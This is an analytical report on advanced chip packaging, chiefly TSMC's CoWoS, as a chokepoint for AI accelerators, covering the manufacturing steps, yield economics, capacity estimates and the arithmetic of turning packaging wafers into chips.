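# Advanced chip packaging as an AI chokepoint, and how fast it is spreading

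## What advanced packaging is and why AI chips need it

Packaging is the stage of chipmaking that turns a die, a bare piece of silicon cut from a wafer, into a component that fits on a circuit board. Every chip has a package, which protects the die, brings power in, lets heat out, and connects the die's tiny contacts to the board's much coarser wiring. In advanced packaging, several dies share a single package and exchange data over connections far denser than a circuit board allows.

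The chips that train and run AI models, called accelerators, depend on advanced packaging. An accelerator such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU has one or more processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) joins processor to memory for most of the world's accelerators. It does this mainly in Taiwan, using a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which the trade publication I-Connect007 dates to 2012. This could give TSMC, and any government that can tell it what to do, control over who gets AI chips. How long that control would last depends on how fast other firms and countries learn to do the same work in volume.

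### One accelerator, from wafer to server

Nvidia designs its chips, including the Rubin GPU that follows Blackwell, but manufactures none of them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung for wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron for the finished products.

The factory starts with a blank silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and builds up circuits on it layer by layer, producing dozens of processor dies per wafer. The industry calls this stage the front end. The back end begins with testing the wafer and cutting it into dies, which takes one to four weeks, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates. The HBM stacks arrive from outside, each made of several memory dies (twelve in Rubin's case) with vertical wires running through the silicon. TSMC sets processor dies and memory stacks side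 by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the fine wiring between them. The interposer goes on a substrate, a laminated board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the circuit board. After final tests the package ships, and a contract manufacturer builds it into a server.

Epoch AI puts the fabrication of the processor die roughly 16 weeks before shipment and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. So if an accelerator ships at the start of December, its silicon was in the factory in mid-August and entered packaging in early October, by which time the memory had to be on hand. The 16-week figure is less certain, because Epoch AI uses 12 weeks in the FAQ to its dataset and 10 in the methodology, where the count runs from the finished wafer. The packaging figure is eight weeks in all three places, with a range of six to ten in the methodology. These are all times for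 one chip to pass through an existing line. Leverage depends on how long it takes to build a new line and get a customer to accept it.

Packaging is also fairly cheap compared with the chips it holds. Epoch AI estimates that components for the accelerators of four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $8.3 billion for CoWoS and $31.5 billion for memory. When a package fails, the processor dies and memory already attached to it are scrapped. Moving to a cheaper or less experienced packager therefore saves money on only about a sixth of the bill while putting most of the rest at risk, which partly explains why designers are slow to move.

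### Why the dies have to sit so close together

A language model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, are stored in memory, and the processor has to read them again for each step of text it generates. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes text generation as inherently limited by memory, meaning that the arithmetic units wait for data. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

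A rough sum shows the stakes. Nvidia gives Rubin up to 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, and a peak bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. Suppose a model's weights fill 220 GB. One full read from HBM takes a hundredth of a second. Over the link from the GPU to its host computer, which carries up to 256 gigabytes per second, the same read would take most of a second. (Real systems share each read among many users, and many models use only part of their weights at a time, but the ratio between the two links stays where it is.)

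HBM is fast mostly because it sends data over many connections at once. An ordinary memory chip has 4 to 16 data pins, while an HBM chip has thousands (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*). The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, specifies 2,048 data signals per stack at up to 8 gigabits per second each, for a total of up to 2 terabytes per second. Rubin's 288 GB works out to eight stacks, so it needs more than 16,000 data wires between memory and processor.

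The connections between the processor and off-chip memory also have to fit in a narrow space, because the memory sits along the edges of the processor die. Each memory device takes up 4 to 15 millimetres of edge, according to *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory choices for AI chips. A designer who runs out of edge cannot simply add another memory device, and has to get more data through each millimetre.

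Ordinary packaging struggles to fit the connections an HBM stack needs. The solder bumps that connect a die to a normal substrate are 150 to 200 micrometres apart, according to *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging many dies in one package. An HBM stack is about 11 millimetres wide, so even at the tighter spacing, a row along its edge holds only about 73 bumps. Its 2,048 signals would need about 28 rows, not counting bumps for power and ground, and the wires from the back rows would have to run between the bumps in front. A silicon interposer avoids this problem because its wiring is far finer, but its wires lose more of the signal. *HexaMesh* puts the maximum length for fast links on a silicon interposer at about 2 millimetres.

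Moving data farther also takes more energy. Fetching a byte from memory chips takes roughly a hundred times the energy of fetching it from the processor die itself, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference chip, estimates that moving data within a memory die takes 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre. At Rubin's 22 terabytes per second, that rate would add about 35 watts for each extra millimetre. GPUs have little power to spare for this. Olgun and colleagues measured memory power of up to 248 watts on Nvidia's older H200, about 35% of that GPU's total power budget.

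Most of the energy saving comes from linking dies within a shared package instead of across a circuit board, and advanced packaging adds a smaller saving. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of multi-die designs for self-driving cars, gives figures for UCIe, an open standard for links between dies. A UCIe link uses 0.5 picojoules per bit in an ordinary package and 0.25 in an advanced one. The review rates UCIe as more than ten times as energy-efficient as PCIe, the usual link across a circuit board.

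The ordinary package carries at most 224 gigabytes per second for each millimetre of die edge, while the advanced one carries 1,317. At those rates, Rubin's memory traffic would need 98 millimetres of edge in the ordinary package and 17 in the advanced one. The largest die a factory can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, which gives it a perimeter of 118 millimetres, and some of that edge has to serve other links. HBM does not use UCIe, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

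That maximum die size is itself a reason to use advanced packaging. A lithography tool, which prints circuits onto the wafer, exposes at most about 858 square millimetres at once, an area known as the reticle size. Rubin's two processor dies are each around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), so neither can grow much. To use more silicon, a designer has to put several dies in one package and link them tightly enough to work as one processor. Nvidia had also planned a four-die Rubin package but, according to HWCooling, reportedly dropped it because of technical problems.

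### Ordinary packaging is a different business

Most of the world's chip packaging is much simpler than this. A washing machine controller, for example, is a single die in its own package, with relatively few, widely spaced contacts. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) have done this kind of work for decades in Taiwan, mainland China, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and elsewhere in Asia. Buyers can choose from many suppliers, and no single government controls the supply.

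The most common error in the debate is confusing conventional packaging with advanced packaging. Some people point to the large packaging industries in China or Malaysia and conclude that AI packaging has already spread. Others hear that TSMC dominates "packaging" and think it has a monopoly on a step that every chip goes through.

"Packaging" can refer to two different stages of production. In consecutive sentences, Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes the company using CoWoS for "semiconductor packaging" and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet doing the "assembly, testing and packaging of our final products", which happens much later. A more useful question about any new packaging plant is whether it can put HBM beside a large processor die, in volume, for a designer who has accepted the result.

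The border between the two could move. In 2026 JEDEC published the SPHBM4 standard, which puts the same memory dies as HBM4 on a new base die that needs only 512 data signals and runs each four times as fast. With fewer signals, the bumps can sit further apart, so the stack can go on an ordinary organic substrate with no silicon interposer. If accelerator designers adopted it, many more firms could attach fast memory.

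TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) lists several drawbacks of SPHBM4: added latency and power use, a possible need for a glass-core substrate, and an unclear timeline. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* adds that the standard will not ease the memory shortage, since it uses the same large memory dies. For now, SPHBM4 is little more than a reason to doubt that interposers will always be necessary.

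### What would make packaging a chokepoint

Several kinds of firm help make an AI accelerator. Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google specify the chip and place the orders. Foundries, chiefly TSMC, fabricate the dies. Memory makers supply the HBM, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do so on a large scale. OSATs such as ASE, Amkor and JCET package chips that other firms have made. Tool and materials suppliers provide the lithography machines, bonding equipment and substrates. TSMC is unusual in being both a foundry and the main advanced packager, so a designer that buys dies from TSMC can have them packaged there too.

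A step in this chain is a chokepoint if it passes all three of these tests: the product is impossible or much worse without it, few firms can perform it, and a buyer who loses access cannot find or build a replacement soon. If many firms can perform a necessary step, none of them has much power, and even a sole supplier keeps its power for only six months if a rival could replace it in that time.

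"Soon" needs a yardstick, and the sensible one is how long the buyer can hold out on stocks, older chips and second-best designs.

AI chips largely depend on advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot reach the density that modern AI chips require. Some designs do not use HBM. Groq and Cerebras keep data in memory on the processor silicon itself, which is very fast but holds far less. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes this as giving up capacity for bandwidth. Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology, so the approach deserves to be taken seriously. But the accelerators that the big designers buy in bulk still use HBM, and a buyer without access to HBM packaging would have only a few specialised chips to choose from.

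Epoch AI's argument is sound, but it shows only that AI chips need advanced packaging, not how many firms can do the work or how quickly a new one could start. At present, TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI.

There is less public evidence on how quickly suppliers can be replaced. The *2026 Annual Report* warns that qualifying a new foundry or subcontractor, which means testing its production line before accepting it, can bring extra expense and delay. It also says that Nvidia has seen lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. Companies write such passages to cover everything that might go wrong, so they show that replacement is difficult but not how long it takes for packaging in particular.

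Packaging can be a chokepoint even when it is not in short supply. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the tightest as TSMC expanded packaging capacity. The expansion helped designers who were waiting for chips, but it did not reduce TSMC's power to refuse a customer, because a sole supplier can turn customers away even when it has spare capacity.

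Chip fabrication and lithography pass the same tests today. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The question is whether packaging will gain more suppliers, and faster replacements, before fabrication and lithography do. If it does, export controls that rest on packaging alone will lose their force first, though a country that had learnt to package chips would still need a supplier of processor dies and memory.

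## How CoWoS is made and which steps are hard to copy

A firm that wants to package accelerators without TSMC has to reproduce about half a dozen steps. None needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and most use types of equipment that chip factories and packaging plants have run for decades. The hard part is doing all of them over a very large area, on parts worth thousands of dollars, with almost no failures.

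### Making the interposer

In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is a piece of silicon that usually has wiring but no transistors. The factory etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which will carry power and signals down to the substrate. It then adds several layers of fine horizontal wiring on top to link the dies with each other, often with capacitors built in to steady the power supply.

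This takes etching, plating, polishing and lithography tools, but old lithography is good enough. According to AnandTech's *3DFabric*, silicon interposers are often made with a 65-nanometre process or similar, which was state of the art in the mid-2000s. A badly filled via or a broken wire shows up as an open circuit in electrical testing. If the factory catches it at this stage, the loss is small because nothing expensive has been mounted on the interposer yet.

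An interposer's size causes more trouble than the fineness of its wires. An interposer bigger than one reticle needs several exposures side by side, with wires that meet exactly at the seams, a process called stitching. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes silicon interposers of about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles, stitched from four masks. Hu, Liang and colleagues expected four reticles to be extremely challenging. As interposers grow, the extra masks slow production and the seams get harder to control. Each wafer also holds fewer interposers, so every defect ruins a larger share of the output.

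### Joining the dies to it

Processor dies and memory stacks arrive already tested ("known-good dies"), with solder microbumps on their undersides. A placement machine sets each one face down on the interposer, and an oven melts the solder to form the joints. The plant then washes away the flux, a chemical that helps solder stick, and runs a liquid resin called underfill under the dies to hold the joints in place. A moulding compound fills the space around the dies.

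None of this involves lithography, and ordinary packaging plants do a coarser version of it every day. But the microbumps in CoWoS are only 30 to 60 micrometres apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that bonding at spacings below 100 micrometres is much less common. A die that lands slightly off target can leave some bumps unconnected or short two neighbouring bumps. Leftover flux can keep the underfill from filling the gap under the die.

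These faults are hard to find because the joints are hidden under the dies. An electrical test shows that a connection has failed, but the plant needs X-rays to see why. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) examines images of Nvidia's P100, an early CoWoS GPU, and identifies the microbumps and the wiring just beneath them as the hardest area to inspect. A half-cracked bump is even harder to detect because it can conduct normally at room temperature and fail once the chip heats up.

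Heating in the oven also bends the assembly. Its materials expand by different amounts, so parts joined while hot pull against each other as they cool. *DarwinWafer* (2025), which describes a research machine with 64 small dies on one silicon interposer, reports significant warping after the solder step. The team attached blank pieces of silicon around the edge to resist it. A warped wafer may not sit flat in the next machine, and its outer bumps can miss their contacts.

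### Thinning, the substrate and the final tests

The copper vias still end inside the silicon, so a grinder thins the wafer from the back until they are exposed. WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* puts this step after the dies are attached, so a crack can destroy several packages' worth of processors and memory at once. The plant then forms larger solder bumps on the back, a step that needs only coarse lithography, and saws the wafer into modules.

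Each module goes through another oven to join it to its substrate. The mismatch in expansion is greatest at this step, because the substrate is mostly plastic resin and glass fibre, which expand far more than silicon. Hu and colleagues' test interposer measured 43 by 58 millimetres, so its far edge was 29 millimetres from the centre. Suppose the difference in expansion is 12 parts per million per degree and the package cools by 200 degrees. Over those 29 millimetres, an unrestrained substrate would shrink about 70 micrometres more than the silicon, and the bumps between them are only 150 to 200 micrometres apart.

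Either the bumps deform or the whole package bows. According to *Floorplet* (2023), a study of how to lay out multi-die packages, warping can crack both dies and substrates, and the bumps at the interposer's edge are the most likely to deform. Under the study's formula, doubling an interposer's width makes it bow at least four times as much at its edge, given the same materials and temperatures.

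The plant then tests the finished package with expensive electrical testers, which are in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that some customers' products now need more testers, so the company has had to spend more on them.

A new process also has to pass slower tests before anyone trusts it. Hu and colleagues put packages through 1,500 temperature cycles between −40 and 125 °C, 264 hours of hot, humid air and 1,500 hours of storage at 150 °C, then checked whether the resistance of the connections had changed. The storage test alone takes about nine weeks, and spending more money doesn't shorten it.

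This largely explains why buying the machines is not enough. A different underfill changes how the package bends and therefore the load on the bumps, which may mean changing the oven temperature or the thickness of the mould. Engineers have to test these combinations by trial and error, and each serious attempt uses up good parts and takes weeks of testing. A newcomer can hire people who have done it before, and published papers describe many of the basic mechanisms, though not the exact settings for a particular chip.

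### Why large packages moved to CoWoS-L

TSMC now sells CoWoS in three versions, which differ in the interposer. The silicon one described so far is CoWoS-S. It gives very fine wiring, but TSMC's *CoWoS®* page lists its maximum interposer size as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends one of the other two versions for anything larger.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of copper wiring in a polymer. The polymer is slightly flexible, so it cushions the bumps when the substrate and the dies pull in different directions. This design also avoids having to make a large piece of silicon. The drawback is coarser wiring, with lines 2 micrometres wide. CoWoS-R has been in volume production since 2023.

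CoWoS-L puts fine silicon wiring only where dies connect to each other. Small silicon bridges sit in a sheet of moulding compound, and coarser copper layers on both sides carry the other connections. In the process Hu and colleagues describe, the plant first grows copper pillars on a temporary carrier wafer and places the tested bridges between them. It then fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a layer of wiring. The processor dies and memory go on top, much as in CoWoS-S. Their test package had more than ten bridges, with lines as narrow as 0.8 micrometres.

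A rough calculation shows the advantage of small bridges over a large interposer. If a silicon process leaves one fatal defect per 100 square centimetres, scattered at random, the chance that a piece has no defect is *e*^(−area × defect density). That chance is 78% for an interposer of 25 square centimetres, the largest in Hu and colleagues' account, and 62% for one of 5.5 reticles. It is 99% for a bridge of one square centimetre, and the plant can discard defective bridges before joining them to anything valuable. Each bridge also fits within a single exposure, so it has no seams.

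For a would-be competitor this cuts both ways. A packaging company with no wafer factory of its own could, in principle, buy the bridges from any foundry with a mature process. It would then face a harder assembly job, because more than ten bridges have to end up in exactly the right place in a material that can shift them as it sets. (Intel's rival method, EMIB, also uses bridges but sets them in the substrate.)

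TSMC started volume production of CoWoS-L in 2024, with interposers 3.5 times the size of a reticle. It said in its 2025 annual report that several products with larger interposers were due to enter volume production in 2026.

### What a failed package costs

Suppose each package contains processor dies and memory that cost $10,000. At a 98% yield, 20 of every 1,000 packages fail and the customer loses $200,000 of parts. At 90%, 100 fail and the loss is $1 million.

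To offset its lower yield by charging less, the second packager would have to charge about half the going rate. In Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, CoWoS cost about 19% as much as the components it joined, or $1,900 here. If the customer pays for every package started and bears the cost of the failures, each working accelerator costs about $12,140 at a 98% yield. To match that at 90%, the packager would have to charge roughly $930. The percentage discount is the same if the parts cost $5,000 or $20,000.

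Even at half price, the customer gets 80 fewer accelerators from the same 1,000 sets of parts. When memory is scarce, the customer may not be able to buy replacements, so a discount alone may not win the order.

Both yields in this example come from a news article, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). It reports that Yuan Li-pen, a TSMC vice president, told a company symposium in May 2026 that the yield of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages had passed 98%. It also mentions reports of about 90% for EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's process. The comparison is shaky because TSMC was speaking to its own customers, the Intel figure has no named source, and the article doesn't give the size of Intel's package or specify which steps either figure covers.

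The gap also needn't last. A rival that raised its yield from 90% to 95% would halve its losses. And a rival's low yield protects TSMC best when TSMC has room for more orders, because the calculation assumes that the customer has a choice. If TSMC has no capacity to offer, a 90% yield elsewhere means 900 accelerators instead of none, and most designers would take them.

### Packages keep getting bigger

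Anyone copying CoWoS now has to match a much larger package than in 2012. WikiChip lists interposers of 1.25 reticles in 2012, 2 reticles in 2020 and 3 reticles in 2022. TSMC (2026) announced in April that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks, and a larger one for 2029. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the earlier roadmap stopped at 9.5 reticles and that the 2029 version would have up to 24 memory stacks.

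On TSMC's October earnings call, Wei said the company had five-reticle packages in volume production (presumably rounding down the 5.5), with very good yields, and that he thought no other company could do the same, according to a Chinese report on the call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Versions of nine and fourteen reticles were in development.

Those will be difficult even for TSMC. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles measures about 69 millimetres on a side, and one of 14 reticles about 110. By *Floorplet*'s formula, the larger one would bow at least two and a half times as much with the same materials. Larger packages also have more joints to get right. If a package with ten dies has a yield of 98% and every die carries the same independent risk, one with thirty would have a yield of about 94%, and each failure could waste three times as many dies.

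A competitor that masters today's largest package in 2028 may therefore still be a generation behind. That lag matters for Nvidia, which wants the biggest package available for its flagship, but much less for a country or company cut off from TSMC. Such a buyer would gladly take a three-reticle package, which was the limit in 2022 and still holds several processor dies and eight memory stacks. It would need more packages to get the same computing power, and the resulting system would use more electricity and have slower links between chips.

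### CoPoS and the move from wafers to panels

Very large packages fit badly on a round wafer. A square interposer of nine reticles is about 88 millimetres wide. Five fit on a 300-millimetre wafer in a regular grid, and the rest of the area is wasted. TSMC plans to address this with CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which uses rectangular panels. The first panels will measure 310 by 310 millimetres, according to a TrendForce analysis in TechNews' *台積電加速布局 CoPoS，台灣面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉 FOPLP 卡位玻璃基板先機* (2026). Such a panel has only 36% more area than the wafer but would hold nine of these interposers.

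The panels are glass. *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first demonstration tools are already in place at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary. TrendForce expects TSMC to spend 2026 validating equipment and materials and to begin trial production in 2027. When asked about glass in July, Wei said that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, which Wei did not name, needed about another year to mature. This is consistent with TrendForce's timeline.

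A Korean report said TSMC could mass-produce panel packages as early as 2027, but people in Taiwan's chip industry thought that was too soon, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026). DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) considers commercialization unlikely before 2030. Outsiders have little information because TSMC's suppliers are under a gag order, according to Chen's *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (2026). 2030 seems the safer date to plan around. CoWoS-L went from a conference paper in 2023 to volume production in 2024, but it could use existing wafer equipment, which CoPoS can't.

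Glass is the main obstacle. The "TGV" in DIGITIMES's title stands for through-glass vias, the vertical wires that glass needs in place of through-silicon vias. *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency CNA, reports that mass-production yield is a key hurdle for glass-core substrates, which have a sheet of glass in the middle instead of resin.

Glass may work well in the substrate of a package but poorly in the interposer above it. Zafar (2026), in *TSMC Bets on Glass for CoWoS as Silicon-Mimicking Thermals Beat Organic Substrates*, reports that glass substrates respond to heat more like silicon than ordinary resin ones do, which should reduce bending. But *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) reports that glass interposers warp about ten times as much as silicon ones, enough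 to rule them out above a certain size.

A switch from round wafers to square glass panels could give other firms an opening. TSMC will have to relearn much of what it knows about handling wafers, and display makers have handled large glass sheets for decades. One of them, Innolux, is already working with TSMC, Zafar reports. Samsung entered panel packaging before TSMC did, according to TechNews. If equipment makers solve the problems with glass and sell their machines to everyone, a latecomer could skip the wafer stage.

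In the near term, though, the change probably helps TSMC. It is testing the tools first, it already has customers whose chips it can use to prove the process, and it can keep selling CoWoS until the panels work. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that TSMC does not expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors, and that it says wafer-based packaging can scale to 58 large dies in one package. A wafer line that a competitor builds today should therefore be useful for years, but the competitor may have to pay for a panel line before it has earned back the cost of the wafer line.

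## How to estimate CoWoS capacity and who holds it

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but it occasionally gives a growth rate. In May 2026 it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The monthly figures in the press are outsiders' estimates, usually given in wafers per month, meaning the number of interposer wafers that TSMC's lines could process in a month.

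### Where the estimates come from

Equipment makers are the outsiders best placed to estimate CoWoS capacity. TSMC has to tell them in advance how many tools it will want, and they can see how big its new buildings are and how far construction has got. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that suppliers gauge the 2027 expansion from these signs. A supplier that knows how many wafers its own machine handles can convert the number of machines ordered into wafers per month.

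Banks also work from the demand side, dividing the number of chips they expect each customer to ship by the number of packages that fit on a wafer. Morgan Stanley, whose figures much of the press coverage cites, says it compiles its estimates from checks with Asian suppliers. So the two approaches overlap, and outlets that agree on a number may all be repeating one supplier.

### The series so far

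Epoch AI takes its ranges for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce, and its later figures from a wider mix of sources.

| End of year | Wafers per month at TSMC | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Estimate of installed capacity |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Estimate of installed capacity |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Estimate of installed capacity |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Forecast for a year that is nearly over |
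| 2027 | about 200,000 | Reported target |
| 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | Market talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Morgan Stanley's forecast |

The midpoint of the capacity estimates rose 4.8-fold, from 14,500 at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, so capacity doubled about every 10.6 months. In 2026 the midpoint rises to 130,000, which gives a doubling time of about 13 months. Most of the slowdown came between 2024 and 2025, when the doubling time rose from about 9 months to 13. The doubling time for 2026 could be anywhere from 11 to 18 months, depending on which ends of the estimated ranges are right.

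If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers per month in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028, the doubling time lengthens to about 19 months and then 32. It would still add 60,000 to 70,000 wafers per month of capacity each year, about as many as it added in 2026 and twice as many as in 2025.

The 2026 figure is fairly reliable. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Equipment makers said in July that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). Epoch AI's range of 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026 now looks low.

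The evidence for the 2027 target is weaker. The same equipment makers inferred 200,000 from what TSMC had told them and thought it a minimum, while Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes it to "market chatter". Applying TSMC's own growth rate of 80% a year to the 2022 capacity given in 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* (2026), about 10,000 wafers per month, yields about 190,000 in 2027. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, but it suggests that 200,000 is close to what TSMC's public statements imply. The higher figures of 240,000–260,000 have no such support.

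AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) presents 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028. A day earlier, 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026) had attributed the same number to Morgan Stanley as an estimate, so it is safer to treat the number as a forecast.

### From year-end capacity to a year's supply

A year-end figure is the monthly capacity in December. Multiplying the 70,000 for the end of 2025 by twelve gives 840,000 wafers, which overstates capacity for the whole year because TSMC started 2025 at about 37,500 a month.

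Epoch AI estimates each month's capacity by drawing a straight line between the two year-end figures, then adds up the months. The monthly average for 2025 is 53,750 wafers, so the year's supply is about 645,000.

The next step is to match wafers to chips. Because chips ship about eight weeks after packaging, those shipped in 2025 used packaging capacity from roughly November 2024 to early November 2025, when average capacity was lower than in calendar 2025. The midpoints above give just under 590,000 wafers for that period, within Epoch AI's range of 580,000–625,000. Epoch AI's fuller methodology instead keeps packaging supply in its original quarter and assigns two-thirds of each quarter's chip shipments to the previous quarter.

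Epoch AI sets a low, a most likely and a high value for each uncertain input, including capacity, yield, lag and packages per wafer. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a random value for each input, favouring those near the most likely one, and calculates what share of supply each designer used. Epoch AI reports the median share and the range that holds 90% of the results.

That range reflects only the disagreement among published estimates. If SemiWiki and TrendForce are both too low, the answer is wrong and the range doesn't show it. The straight line is also a simplification, because capacity may jump when a new plant opens. The resulting error matters more for a single quarter than for a year.

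Epoch AI's estimates are mostly close to other estimates, where they exist. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 81,000 against JP Morgan's 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure is for Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs and also has other customers.

### How good the forecasts have been

In June 2025 DIGITIMES projected that TSMC would reach 88,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. If the actual figure is 130,000, the projection was about a third too low.

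DIGITIMES expected capacity to grow 26% in 2026, which implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025. That starting point matches current estimates, but growth was about 86%. DIGITIMES considered a shortage in 2026 unlikely because it thought that Nvidia's orders would weaken and that US export rules would cut sales to China. In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei was still calling capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

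DIGITIMES's forecast for all of 2026 missed by less. It expected 1.313 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging worldwide, with 28% from other firms, which leaves about 945,000 for TSMC. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, the total is 1.2 million, so the forecast was about a fifth too low. Annual totals are easier to predict because much of a year's supply comes from lines that are already running when the year starts.

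Morgan Stanley's forecast for the end of 2026 also started low. It was 100,000 until November 2025, when the bank raised it to 120,000–130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025).

Earlier forecasts were too low, but those for 2027 may not be, and some have recently been revised down. In July, 华尔街见闻 reported that Morgan Stanley expected customers to want 2.68 million wafers in 2027. By September the bank had cut its forecast to 2.51 million, partly because packagers other than TSMC were expanding more slowly than it had expected. TSMC can also still change its plans. Tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so it could order some of the equipment for late 2027 as late as early spring that year.

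### From wafers to accelerators

Turning wafers into accelerators takes one line of arithmetic:

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

The middle term is the difficult one. Engineers often estimate how many dies fit on a wafer with the formula π*d*²/(4*S*) − π*d*/√(2*S*), where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the die's area. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the wafer's round edge. The formula works well for hundreds of small dies but becomes unreliable when only a few very large ones fit.

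Drawing the interposers as rectangles on the wafer gives a better estimate. The table below assumes that the interposers are square, that they sit in a regular grid so a saw can cut straight across, and that the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable.

| Interposer size | Side | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Formula | Squares that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 reticles | 55 mm | 23.5 | 11.4 | 14 |
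| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 15.0 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 9 reticles | 88 mm | 9.2 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 5.9 | −0.2 | 2 |

Simple division promises far too many packages. The formula gives too few, and for the largest size it gives less than none.

Suppose every wafer carries 3.5-reticle packages at the end of 2025 and 5.5-reticle packages at the end of 2026, with a 98% yield in both years. Monthly output is then 70,000 × 14 × 0.98, or about 960,000 packages, at the end of 2025, and 130,000 × 9 × 0.98, or about 1.15 million, at the end of 2026. Wafer capacity rises by 86%, but the number of packages rises by only 19%.

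Computing power may have risen by more than 19%, because each package is now 57% larger and can hold more silicon. A wafer carries about 49 reticles' worth of interposer at either package size. For these sizes, wafers per month is therefore a reasonable guide to the amount of silicon inside the chips, though a poor one to how many chips are made.

At 14 reticles, the wafer count stops being a good guide even to total package area. Only two square packages of that size fit on a wafer, and they use just 28 reticles' worth of it. If TSMC made nothing else in 2028, its 260,000 wafers a month would yield about 510,000 packages. Their total area would be only 13% more than that of the packages from 130,000 wafers a month in 2026. Long, thin packages would help, since three rectangles of 80 by 150 millimetres fit side by side on a wafer.

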